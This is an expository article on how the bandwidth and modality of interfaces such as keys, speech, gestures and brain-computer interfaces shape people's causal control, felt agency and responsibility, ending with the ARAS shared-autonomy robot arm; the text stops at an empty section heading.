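# How the Speed and Form of an Interface Affect Who Is in Control, the Person or the AI

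## What an interface carries and what it means to be in control

A user interface is what a person uses to instruct a machine and learn what it has done. The input device may be a keyboard, a joystick, a microphone, a camera that follows gestures or a set of electrodes that records brain activity. Each limits how much a person can express in a given time, and many machines can perform more actions than the input can distinguish. Software then supplies the missing detail by predicting what the person wants. Engineers and psychologists have measured how this prediction affects people's control over machines, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about who should be responsible for the results.

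*Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot arm for people with severe paralysis that accepts three signals: left, right and neutral, meaning no signal. The arm has seven actions, which are moving left, right, forward or backward, holding still, grasping and releasing. Suppose a woman wants a particular mug put in a particular bin. She signals left a few times and stops. The arm moves left, reaches forward, closes on the mug and lifts it. She had no signal for "forward" or "grasp", so the software used a camera image and her last few inputs to choose those actions. It is unclear who moved the mug, because the arm would probably have gone to a different one if she had signalled right, but she could not have ordered the grasp.

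### Bandwidth and modality

Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries from the person to the machine. Modality is the form of the input, such as a key press, a spoken word, a gesture or a brain signal. Either can change without the other, though people often confuse them because familiar modalities have familiar speeds. A single button and a voice command limited to "yes" and "no" offer the same two choices in different forms. Unrestricted speech can carry far more information than the button, because a speaker can name any object in the room.

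An interface that can carry more information does not necessarily make people feel more in control. In *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle compared voice commands with keyboard input and found that people had less sense of having caused the result when they spoke. Replacing a button with a microphone may therefore let users convey more information but make them feel less in control.

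### Bits per selection

Bandwidth is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so four options take two bits and eight take three. Each of the arm's three signals can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while a free choice among its seven actions would take log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The camera and the software's prior, which is the probabilities it assigns to the actions before it receives the person's input, have to supply the other 1.2 bits at every step.

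Real channels also make mistakes. For brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands or text, the usual measure comes from Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2000), in *Brain–Computer Interface Technology*, who took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. With N options and a probability P that the device selects the one the user wanted, the information per selection is:

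B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey. The other two terms, which are never positive, subtract the uncertainty about the intended option that remains after the device produces its output. The output is right with probability P, and otherwise the intended option is one of the N − 1 others. When P falls to chance, 1/N, the terms cancel and the channel conveys no information.

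For a speller with 36 characters and 90% accuracy, the first term is log₂ 36 = 5.17, the second is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = −0.14, and the third is 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/35) = −0.85. They add up to about 4.19 bits. One error in ten thus removes nearly a fifth of the information, because the reader does not know which letter is wrong. Small gains in accuracy matter a good deal for the same reason. Wolpaw and colleagues point out that a two-choice device at 90% accuracy carries twice as much information as one at 80%.

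Dividing the bits per selection by the time per selection gives a rate. In 2000 the best BCIs reached 5 to 25 bits per minute. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the same formula and gives a theoretical maximum of 0.83 bits per second, or about 50 bits per minute, for ten targets and one error-free selection every four seconds.

Measured rates support treating bandwidth and modality as separate. *The Mind-Writing Pupil* tests an interface that reads a person's choice from the size of the pupil, which changes with attention. The rate was 2.58 bits per minute with two options and 4.55 with four, an increase of about three quarters with the same modality. The higher figure may be inflated, because one of the ten participants failed to meet the training criteria and did not take the four-option test. *Comparison of Four Control Methods for a Five-Choice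 Assistive Technology* had people make the same five-way choice through brain signals, at 20.9 bits per minute, and through an eye-tracker, at 28.2. The eye-tracker was slightly slower per selection, at 5.1 seconds against 4.8, but it made no errors.

The formula has known faults, which are worst for language. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, object that it treats all options as equally likely, every selection as independent of the last, and errors as random. English violates the first two assumptions. After a "q", for example, the next letter is almost certainly "u", so a user who selects it gives the computer very little information. When they recalculated the results of an earlier 36-character speller, a rate of 25.2 bits per minute fell to 12.9 once they allowed for letter frequencies and the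 two preceding characters. It rose again to 18.1 when they counted the information in near misses, since a wrong selection tends to lie close to the right one. They also show that a person who makes mistakes and corrects them can score higher than one who types the same text in the same time without mistakes. A quoted bit rate is best read as an estimate that depends on what the calculation assumes about the user's likely choices.

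### Causing, feeling and answering for a result

Bandwidth does not determine who was in control. An emergency stop button carries at most one bit, but it controls whether a whole production line runs. The question about the cup also mixes three things. Causal control is how much the outcome would change if the person's input changed. The sense of agency, or felt control, is the experience of causing an action and its result. Assigned responsibility is the blame, credit, liability or authorship that other people or the law give to someone.

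Causing an outcome, feeling that you caused it, and being answerable for it can fall to three different people. Suppose a man asleep on the sofa rolls onto the remote control and rents a film. He caused the rental, but he felt nothing and nobody blames him. At that moment his small daughter is pressing buttons on a spare remote that has no batteries. She sees the film start and is sure that she did it. His wife is at work and knows nothing about it, but she holds the account and owes the rental fee.

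Laboratory results show milder versions of the first two cases. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews an experiment in which Sato and Yasuda made an event match what people expected, which gave them a false sense of agency over it even though someone or something else had produced it. The paper also describes work by Obhi and Hall, in which people pressed a key alongside a computer partner to produce a tone. Even when participants knew that they had caused the tone themselves, they showed no intentional binding, which is the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists use this tendency as an indirect sign of felt control. The result fits a distinction that Limerick and colleagues take from Synofzik between the *feeling* of agency, which is immediate and unreflective,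 and the *judgement* of agency, which is an explicit belief about who did what.

Causal control comes in degrees, which can be measured in more than one way. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss a measure that gives each agent a share of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that agent's action decisive. If a committee of five passes a motion by three votes to two, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the share is 1. If all five vote in favour, two of the others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 2 and the share is a third. Douer and Meyer consider this measure of limited use for machines because it applies to a single past event in which everyone's actions are known, whereas a designer needs the average effect of the person's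 input over the situations that may arise. In the case of the arm, the effect in one event can differ from the average. If only one mug stands on the table, the software may well reach for it whatever the woman signals, so her input changes little in that run, though it may change a great deal over a month of crowded tables.

The responsibility assigned to an operator may not match either measure. Douer and Meyer distinguish an operator's *role* responsibility, the duties that come with the post, from the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. Employers can assign duties without giving the operator the means to fulfil them, and the law may still hold the operator fully liable for harm he or she did little to cause.

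### Choosing a goal and steering a movement

How much bandwidth a person needs depends on what they are trying to specify. Wolpaw (2007), in *Brain–computer interfaces as new brain output pathways*, distinguishes two strategies. In process control, the user's brain signal has to direct each movement of a cursor or artificial limb and correct it along the way. In goal selection, the user indicates only the target, and software manages the movement. Goal selection needs much less bandwidth. For example, choosing one of three mugs and one of three bins takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, for the whole task, while steering the arm by choosing among seven actions might take 2.8 bits for every step.

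Wolpaw adds that goal selection is closer to how bodies work. When an arm reaches, the spinal cord and other regions handle much of the fast correction, so the cortex does not manage every muscle. On this view, a person who delegates the details to software gives up something they never consciously controlled.

Royer and He made the first direct comparison of goal selection and process control in *Goal selection versus process control in a brain-computer interface* (2009). Eight people moved a cursor with brain signals recorded from the scalp, using three versions based on goal selection and two based on process control, all driven by the same control signal. Goal selection was faster, produced more hits and had a higher information rate, and it was more accurate for seven of the eight people. *Goal selection versus process control while learning to use a brain-computer interface* (Royer,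 Rose and He, 2011) studied twenty beginners and found that goal selection also took less training. Both samples were small and consisted of healthy young adults, but the results agree.

This advantage depends on the goal being on the machine's list. As Rabiee and colleagues note, many everyday goals lie on a continuum, such as exactly where to set an object down or how large a piece to cut, and simple commands cannot specify a point on it. A user with a narrow channel may have full control over which of three bins the mug goes into, but none over where it would go on a shelf.

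Speech is harder still. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, contrast an implant that would turn imagined speech into sound with a wheelchair that takes four brain commands and avoids obstacles by itself. The wheelchair's user wants to reach the other side of the room and may not care about the path, but a speaker usually cares about the choice of words, which is much of the point of speaking. Speakers also tend to begin with what Maslen and Rainey call hazy intentions. They mean to agree, or to dispute something, and find the words as they go. The user therefore has no finished sentence to select as a goal and needs continuous influence over the wording, which Maslen and Rainey call guidance control. The difference is one of degree, since a request for water is nearly as easy to specify as a destination and could be chosen from a short menu of phrases.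 In conversation, software that fills gaps with likely words may produce a fluent sentence that the user did not mean.

### The responsibility gap

Many accounts of responsibility require control because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this idea to learning machines. He follows John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in holding that responsible people must have suitable control over their behaviour and its consequences. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.

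Ordinary practice with machines fits this condition. A manufacturer uses a manual to tell the operator how a device will behave, which Matthias describes as a transfer of control to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias then considers a technician who drives a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to deserve blame, so society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learns from video images which terrain is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that led it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that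 the vehicle's decision was based on what it learned after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes harm and no person had enough control over its actions to be fairly held responsible. He thinks such cases will become more common because useful machines have to learn while in operation, and learning by trial involves error.

His argument depends on unpredictable learning, but in the first Mars case, delay and poor visibility were enough to remove the technician's control without any learning. A narrow interface with predictive software can combine both problems, since the person can say little and cannot fully foresee what the software will add.

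Critics can reply that responsibility does not require full control. Maslen and Rainey cite Walter Glannon's view that a user who knows a device's limits and the likelihood of various outcomes may be responsible for what happens when they use it anyway. Matthias anticipates a similar argument and rejects it, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not help to say who should answer for a particular failure. But he concedes that a manufacturer who fails to advertise a product's dangers might be responsible for selling it.

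Glannon's point narrows the gap but does not close it. People already answer for risks they knowingly and carelessly take, and the same applies to a wheelchair user who enters a crowd with a device that often misreads "stop". Responsibility is difficult to assign when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. For weapons, one response has been to demand meaningful human control, so that a person's involvement makes a real and informed difference to what the system does.

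## Keys, speech, gestures and brain signals: who feels in control

Matthias and Glannon disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible. People can also feel more or less in control than they are. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of each. Gamblers bet more when they start the game themselves, although the odds are the same. Ouija board players push the pointer with their own hands but have little sense of doing it.

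An interface can affect whether people feel in control because it determines what they do, what they sense while doing it and how soon the result follows. Since about 2012, researchers have compared input through keys, skin, speech, gestures and brain signals to find out which ones give people that feeling.

### Prediction, inference and timing

The comparator account explains the sense of agency through prediction. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel, look and sound like. It then compares the prediction with what the person senses. If the two match, the person feels that they acted. Someone who flicks a light switch expects to feel a click and see light at once. If the light comes on two seconds later, the mismatch weakens their feeling of having turned it on.

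Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed instead that people work out afterwards whether they caused something. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions*, people conclude that they did if the action came before the result, the two fit together, and nothing else could have caused the result. A later theory, cue integration, combines both ideas. In this theory, the brain uses signals from the body and outside clues such as timing, and gives most weight to whichever are most reliable at that moment.

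New kinds of input remove some of these signals. Speaking a command produces no sensation in the fingers, and moving a cursor with brain signals involves no muscles. The comparator account and cue integration both suggest that people should therefore feel less in control.

Researchers can test this by asking people, but the answers may reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear. Many therefore use intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its result. Patrick Haggard measured it with a clock that Benjamin Libet had used in earlier work. A hand goes round a small clock face on a screen every 2.56 seconds. The participant presses a button whenever he or she likes and reports where the hand was at that moment. In some blocks of trials the press causes a beep after a fixed delay, and in others it does nothing. The participant also reports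 when the beep came, both after a press and when the computer sounds it unprompted. Each report has an error, the reported time minus the actual time, and the experimenter combines the average errors:

Action binding = error for a press that causes a beep − error for a press alone

Outcome binding = error for a beep alone − error for a beep that a press causes

Total binding = action binding + outcome binding

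Suppose a woman thinks a press happened 10 ms earlier than it did when it does nothing, and 10 ms later than it did when it causes a beep. Her action binding is 20 ms. If she hears a beep as 20 ms late when it occurs alone and 30 ms early when she causes it, her outcome binding is 50 ms. The press and the beep then seem 70 ms closer together than her judgements of each one alone would suggest.

The method is slow. Coyle and colleagues needed 320 trials per person to compare two inputs. Participants also have to watch the clock, which rules out most tasks on a screen, although Maggioni, Hornbæk and colleagues have shown that sounds or taps on the hand can replace it. In the other common method, interval estimation, people estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and the result. A shorter estimate counts as more binding. This method suits visual tasks and needs only one kind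 of trial, but it is less robust and cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the result has shifted.

### Skin, keys and speech

Coyle and colleagues used the clock to compare pressing a keypad with tapping one's own forearm. They took the idea from an earlier device that used the skin as a control panel. A contact microphone on the arm detected taps, and each tap or key press caused a beep 250 ms later. Of the 18 people analyzed, 15 showed more binding when they tapped their skin than when they pressed a key.

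*Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and added a laptop touchpad. This tested whether the skin's advantage came from tapping, since a key has to travel before it registers and a tap is over almost at once. The touchpad produced no more binding than the key. The advantage therefore seems to come from touching the body, perhaps because a person feels a tap on the arm in both the finger and the arm. The difference between skin and key was 0.55 standard deviations, down from 0.91 in the original experiment. Bergström and colleagues put the combined effect at 0.71, which is fairly large for psychology.

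Limerick and colleagues used the same clock to compare speech with a keyboard, but their results are less clear than their conclusion. In the first experiment, people said "Go" or pressed the Enter key to produce a tone. Average binding was almost identical for the two, but it was reliably different from zero only for the key, because the voice results varied so much from person to person.

The delay for speech was also longer than intended. The computer timed it from the end of the word, but people felt that they had acted when they began to speak, about 300 ms earlier, so the real delay was nearer 800 ms than the intended 500. In a second experiment, Limerick and colleagues timed the delay from the start of the word and cut it to 300 ms. Binding for speech disappeared, but the result for the key was not statistically reliable either.

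| Experiment | People analysed | Delay | Average total binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | 18 | 250 ms | skin 109 ms, key 43 ms |
| Bergström and colleagues | 21 | 250 ms | skin 96 ms, key 54 ms, touchpad 41 ms |
| Limerick and colleagues, first | 14 | 500 ms | key 46 ms, voice 46 ms |
| Limerick and colleagues, second | 13 | 300 ms | key 94 ms, voice −10 ms |

Limerick and colleagues concluded that speech reduces the sense of agency because they found significant binding for the key in the first experiment and no significant binding for the voice in either experiment. They report no direct test comparing the two inputs. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even when the two barely differ, and in the first experiment the averages for key and voice were equal. With 13 or 14 people, these experiments could only suggest that speech is worse.

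*How latency, action modality and display modality influence the sense of agency* (Winkler, Stiens and colleagues, 2020) provides better support. In a virtual room, 31 people turned on a lamp, a tablet and a computer by voice or with a button, and the objects responded after 150, 450 or 750 ms. People felt less in control when they used their voice, according to both the implicit measure and their own ratings, except that those who saw the room on an ordinary monitor did not rate voice lower. Longer delays lowered people's ratings of their control but had no significant effect on the implicit measure.

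Limerick and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that speaking uses working memory, which people also need for thinking. Other research has found that people feel less in control when their working memory is more heavily loaded. The second is that speech gives people fewer cues that they have acted. They can see, hear and feel a key go down, but when they speak they only hear the word and feel their mouth move. If the second explanation is right, a vibration in the hand at each command might restore some of the feeling of control.

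Coyle's and Limerick's experiments held bandwidth constant. Each input offered a single command, and the person chose only when to give it, so any difference came from the modality. For the same reason, the results may not apply to ordinary speech. Someone who can say "the blue mug, not the one with the crack" may feel more in control than someone with a single key, even if saying "Go" gives less sense of control than pressing a key.

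### Gestures and the need for touch

*Sense of agency in gesture-based interactions* (Evangelou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from Sussex in which binding was comparable whether people pressed a button in mid-air or a real one. If touch matters as much as the skin experiments suggest, the mid-air gestures should have left people feeling less in control. Binding for gestures was greater when the result was a sound or a sensation on the hand than when it appeared on a screen.

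Evangelou and colleagues, at Goldsmiths in London, tested something closer to a product, an imitation car menu. Their 35 participants held up four fingers for the fan or three for the seat temperature. After 100, 400 or 700 ms, they either saw an animation or felt a pattern on the hand from focused ultrasound, which can stimulate the skin without contact. They judged the interval to be shorter when they felt the result than when they saw it. It made no difference whether the pattern had a meaning, such as a circle for the fan.

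Liu and colleagues removed touch from the key press by having participants move a thumb down through a row of laser beams, which registered the press. Three experiments, with 36 people each, used delays of 250, 550 and 850 ms, and each had a passive condition in which people watched, heard or felt the same events without acting. At 250 ms, people judged the interval 22 ms shorter when they had acted, the usual sign of binding. At 550 ms there was no reliable difference. At 850 ms the effect reversed, and people judged the interval 30 ms longer when they had acted.

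Touch is therefore not necessary for binding, but binding may occur over longer delays with touch. Liu and colleagues cite work by Zhao, who found binding for an ordinary key press at delays from 150 to 1,050 ms. When people released a key, which gives the finger no new contact, binding appeared only from 150 to 250 ms. The comparison is indirect because Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary key in their own experiments. If the difference holds, gesture and camera interfaces need to respond faster than keyboards to give the same feeling of control.

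The reversal at 850 ms is harder to explain. If binding measures agency, people felt less agency after acting than after doing nothing, which is implausible. Something else, such as the effort of timing their own movement, must also affect the estimates at long delays.

The experiments also disagree about feedback. In the Sussex and Goldsmiths experiments, feedback on the skin produced stronger binding than feedback on a screen, whereas Liu and colleagues found no difference in binding between results that people saw, heard or felt. Liu's passive condition may partly explain the disagreement. People's raw estimates depended on the type of feedback even when they had not acted, so subtracting the passive trials removed the difference. Evangelou and colleagues compared estimates only after gestures, so their result could partly reflect how people time touch and vision in general. However, touch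 tended to make intervals seem longer in Liu's data, which is the opposite of what this explanation requires.

### How much help people accept

In all these experiments the participant did the whole task, but Coyle and colleagues also studied what happens when the computer does some of it. People moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to one of two small targets, on the left or the right, and heard a beep after they hit it. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9 on the experimenters' scale. At the mild and medium settings (3 and 6), the software helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At the highest (9), the pointer flew to a target as soon as it left the starting area, even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

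The beep came 150, 400 or 700 ms after the hit, and the 24 people in the analysis estimated the interval. On average, they underestimated it by 17 ms with no help and by 16 ms with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and by 5 ms with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues had expected people to feel gradually less in control as help increased. They suggest instead that there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help without making people feel less in control.

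The evidence for a tipping point is weak. It comes from four settings of one algorithm, the overall test only just reached significance, and the estimates varied by 70 to 86 ms between people. Noticing the help does not seem to be enough to explain the loss of felt control, because participants' comments suggest they noticed the help at the mild setting too.

The participants' causal control also depends on what counts as the outcome. They chose freely between left and right, and the experimenters designed the task so that the software would almost never guess wrong. Participants therefore decided which target the pointer hit at every setting, but they had less influence over its path at higher settings. In the terms of the earlier cursor experiments, the task shifted from process control to goal selection. Participants felt less in control even though they still got the target they chose,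 which suggests that the feeling depends partly on carrying out the movement. A device that needs only the user's goal may be faster and more accurate, but its actions may feel less like the user's own.

### Felt control over brain signals

With a brain-computer interface, a person can control a computer without moving. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) recorded signals from the scalps of 15 people who imagined clenching their left or right hand. Software moved a cursor towards the corresponding side of the screen. An arrow showed participants which hand to imagine clenching, so the experimenters knew which way they were trying to move the cursor. People who could not learn to move the cursor during training did not take part in the experiment.

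Evans and colleagues then delayed the cursor's movement by up to 3.75 seconds, and for eight of the participants they sometimes reversed its direction. In another condition, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signals. After each trial, the participants said whether they had felt in control.

With an accurate and immediate cursor, participants said yes 84% of the time. This fell to 58% at the longest delay. Delays of up to a second had no measurable effect, although delays of 150 to 300 ms can disturb people's sense of control over their own bodies. When the cursor was reversed, participants said yes 20% to 34% of the time. So far the results fit the comparator account, since people felt less in control when the feedback differed from what they expected.

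The results of individual trials suggest that people inferred their control from what they saw. The best predictor of whether they said they had controlled the cursor was how much of the time it moved towards the side the arrow had indicated. Once Evans and colleagues allowed for this, the accuracy with which the software read the person's brain explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. Even when the cursor moved at random, people said on average 39% of the time that they had controlled it, with large differences between individuals. They had no control on those trials, but they usually took credit when the cursor happened to go the right way. This was a reasonable mistake, because in a working device a cursor that goes where the user wants is good evidence of control.

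Evans's participants had only visual feedback. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of the arms and legs) who could also partly feel the result. An implant with 96 electrodes recorded from the part of his brain that controls the hand. Software identified which of four movements he was attempting, such as opening or closing the hand, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to perform it. A screen hid his arm and showed a virtual one in its place.

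On half the trials, Serino and colleagues made the feedback contradict him, so that the hand closed when he had tried to open it, and then asked whether he had been in control. When only the virtual hand provided information, he said yes on 94% of trials with correct feedback and 5% with the opposite movement. When only the muscle stimulation did, he said yes on 98% and 9%. When the real and virtual hands moved in opposite directions, he said yes on 69% of trials if his real hand moved correctly and 52% if the virtual hand did.

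For this man, bodily feedback mattered more than vision, the reverse of what the title of Evans's paper suggests. Cue integration is consistent with both results, because Evans's participants had no bodily feedback to compete with the cursor. But Serino and colleagues tested only one person, who had used the implant for two years and may have learned to recognise the pattern of stimulation for each movement. Answering yes was also not strictly wrong in any condition, because his brain signal had set off every movement, including the ones that went the wrong way. His answers therefore show more about how well the result matched his intention than about whether he had triggered it.

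The feedback also affected his causal control. The software identified the intended movement more accurately when his muscles made that movement. When they made the opposite one, the activity in his motor cortex soon came to resemble the pattern for the movement the stimulator had produced, and his intention became harder to read. An error by the machine could therefore degrade the signal it relied on. Among trials with the same conflicting feedback, accuracy tended to be higher when he felt in control, though it is unclear which was the cause.

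In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) compared a brain interface with the hand. In their first study, 27 people pressed a key with a finger, or imagined moving their hand so that a robotic hand would press it. A tone followed after 100, 500 or 900 ms. The lack of bodily feedback did not appear to reduce the sense of agency, although the experimenters had expected it to, based on both the comparator account and cue integration. Poor control did reduce it. People who controlled the robotic hand better also tended to feel more strongly that it belonged to them.

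Caspar and colleagues deliberately included people whose brain signals the software read correctly only half the time, which meant the channel carried no information. Their results therefore tie the feeling of control to bandwidth more closely than the modality experiments do. A brain signal can feel like one's own action if the machine reads it well enough.

Feedback only partly determines whether a person feels in control of a movement. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalyzed the recordings from the man with the implant, focusing on trials where vision and bodily feedback disagreed. In these trials, he gave different answers to the same feedback. His answers depended partly on a rhythm of about eight cycles per second in his motor cortex. The rhythm's phase, or position in its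 cycle, about a quarter of a second before the movement helped predict whether he would claim the movement as his.

The same phase was related to how the man timed his willed movements on a Libet clock. He judged them to come about 114 ms earlier than movements that the stimulator produced at random. The willed movements he judged especially early tended to begin at the phase that went with a "yes" in the other experiment. Bertoni and colleagues found no such relation for the random movements.

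They then tested 30 healthy people, who imagined a movement to close a virtual hand and rated their control from 1 to 9. Phase before the movement again predicted the ratings, this time in the motor cortex and a neighbouring region that helps prepare movements. These are correlations, because nobody altered the rhythm to see whether felt control would change. Still, they suggest that the state of the brain before an action influences how a person interprets the feedback.

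In this last experiment, the participants' brain signals did not control the virtual hand on two-thirds of the trials, though the participants did not know this. Bertoni and colleagues gave them real control on the remaining trials to keep them convinced, and analysed only the ratings from the sham trials. Those ratings ran from low to high, although the participants had no causal control on any of those trials.

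### A finger that moves early

The sham interface moved a picture of a hand, but electrical muscle stimulation can move a person's real hand. In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) survey devices that do this for physical therapy, sport and games. They note that even slight movements by a machine can change whether people feel that an action is theirs.

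Shunichi Kasahara and colleagues measured how early a computer could move a person's finger without the person losing the feeling of having moved it. Participants had to tap as soon as they saw a signal, and electrodes on the arm made the finger tap before they could tap themselves. If the stimulation came immediately, the tap was very fast, but people felt that the machine had done it. If it came about 160 ms after the signal, they still tapped about 80 ms faster than they could alone, and they tended to feel that they had done it. By then their own command to tap was already on its way, so the movement matched what they were about to do.

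In a later experiment, Kasahara and colleagues trained people with stimulation delivered 40 ms ahead of their normal reaction time. After the electrodes came off, they reacted about 8 ms faster than before training. Training with immediate stimulation, which removed the sense of agency, did not produce this gain, and neither did stimulation that came too late.

Participants in these experiments felt more in control of their taps than they were. If a participant had changed her mind in the last tenth of a second and decided not to tap, the electrodes would have moved her finger anyway. Her decision made little difference to that tap, but she would normally have felt that the tap was hers. She did have control earlier, when she agreed to wear the electrodes and tap at every signal. The feeling also depended on agreement between person and machine, and in these experiments the computer supplied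 the only correct response.

Taken with the random cursor and the sham hand, this suggests that people tend to feel in control when the result matches their intention and arrives when they expect it, whoever produced it. A machine that predicts its user well can satisfy both conditions while ignoring the user's last input. The user is likely to notice only when the prediction is wrong, which may be too late to correct it.

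### Does binding measure agency?

Much of this evidence relies on binding, and some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency at all. They propose that people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they believe one caused the other. A key press and a beep would then seem closer together because people believe the press caused the beep, no matter who pressed the key.

Bergström and colleagues review findings that support the objection. Two groups of researchers found binding when participants merely watched someone else act. Dewey and Knoblich found no correlation between binding and people's own reports of control. They also found none between binding and sensory attenuation, another supposed sign of agency, in which people perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker. Liu and colleagues suggest that beliefs about cause and effect may explain why binding in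 their experiments was the same for sight, sound and touch.

One reply is that intention affects binding even when the causal link stays the same. If a magnetic pulse to the brain or a mechanical arm makes someone press a button, the press still causes the beep, but Coyle and colleagues report that the interval between them tends to seem longer than it was. We would not expect this if binding depended only on believing that the press caused the beep. The comparison of skin with a keypad partly supports this reply, because the tap and the key press produced the beep equally reliably but binding differed. A critic could answer that a tap on the arm makes the causal link more vivid.

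Another reply distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. In their 2014 review, Limerick and colleagues treat binding as a measure of the implicit side and verbal reports as a measure of the explicit side. On this view, the two need not agree, so a missing correlation is no objection. However, if binding need not match anything people say about their control, it is hard to show that it measures a feeling of control and not something else. Bertoni's finding that one brain rhythm predicts both verbal answers and perceived timing is the sort of independent evidence that would help, but the direct comparison comes from a single patient.

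The objection is strong enough that binding results should not be relied on alone. A difference in binding between two interfaces shows that people connect their action and its result more closely with one than with the other. Bergström and colleagues used a game to test the separate question of whether people would also say they had more control.

In the game, 42 people shot at flying saucers using a key, a touchpad or their forearm. They had one bullet for each saucer and played for three minutes with each input, then answered questions about control, effort and ease of use. The forearm scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions about control, but it did not score higher than the key on any of them. The key scored about a tenth higher than the forearm on the degree of control people felt. If binding reflects what users experience, the forearm should have scored highest.

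The likely reason is that the key worked better. Players hit 96% of the saucers with it and 92% with either the forearm or the touchpad, and people with higher hit rates gave higher ratings on the same question. A difference of about three saucers in three minutes was apparently enough to cancel the skin's advantage in the clock task. Bergström and colleagues did not measure binding in the people who played the game, so they could not check whether those with more binding also reported more control. Their results still suggest that users judge their control largely by whether they get what they wanted, so software that improves the result can raise the rating even as it takes over more of the work.

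## A robot arm steered with three signals

The robot arm that accepts only left, right and neutral signals shows how much work software can take over while the person still chooses the result. Rabiee and colleagues call the software ARAS (Adaptive Reinforcement learning for Amplification of limited inputs in Shared autonomy). In shared autonomy, a machine infers the person's goal and combines its own actions with the person's input. In tests with simulated users whose goal stayed the same, moving a mug to a bin took about 31 seconds. For about 20 of those seconds, the arm was moving forward or backward, grasping or releasing, and the users had no signals for these actions. They controlled the arm mainly by influencing the software's estimate of what they wanted.

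### How ARAS infers a goal

A camera above the table records where the mugs, the bins and the arm are. While the gripper is open, the possible goals are the mugs. Once it has closed on a mug, they are the bins. ARAS starts by giving every goal the same probability, then uses the last four time steps to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(evidence | g) × P(g)

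The evidence is the positions from the camera and the signals the person sent. P(evidence | goal) is how likely that evidence would be if the person wanted that goal. The sum runs over every goal g on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a woman wants one of three mugs. She signals "left" 70% of the time when she wants the left mug, 20% when she wants the middle one and 10% when she wants the right one. After one "left", the probability that she wants the left mug is 0.7. After two, multiplying the probabilities for each mug gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, so the left mug's probability is 0.49/0.54, or about 0.91. ARAS adopts a goal only when its probability reaches 0.8, so it would wait for the second signal.

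Below 0.8, ARAS sets the goal to "null". The arm then mostly follows the person's signals, with some correction for noise, or holds still until more signals arrive. She has the most direct control over the arm in this state, but she cannot pick anything up.

Once ARAS has inferred a goal, it edits the camera image so that the gripper and the chosen object stand out and everything else becomes background. A neural network uses this image and the person's recent signals to choose one of the seven actions. If the inference is wrong, the mug she wants is missing from the image, and she has to keep signalling until the probabilities shift.

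The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The reward at each step had three parts:

R = w₁ × progress + w₂ × agreement + w₃ × completion

Progress rises towards 1 as the gripper approaches the inferred goal, and is 0 when the goal is null. Agreement is 1 if the arm's action matches the person's signal and 0 otherwise. Completion is 1 when the task succeeds, −1 when it fails and 0 until then. The weights determine how much each part counts.

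The parts of the reward can conflict. Agreement rewards obedience, but no signal matches "forward" or "grasp", so an arm trained only for agreement would never lift a mug. Progress rewards movement towards the goal that ARAS has inferred, even if the person wants something else. Completion rewards finishing the task successfully. Rabiee and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 simulated tasks and found that it needed more steps when they removed any one of the three parts, and that removing completion did the most harm.

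### How many signals a choice needs

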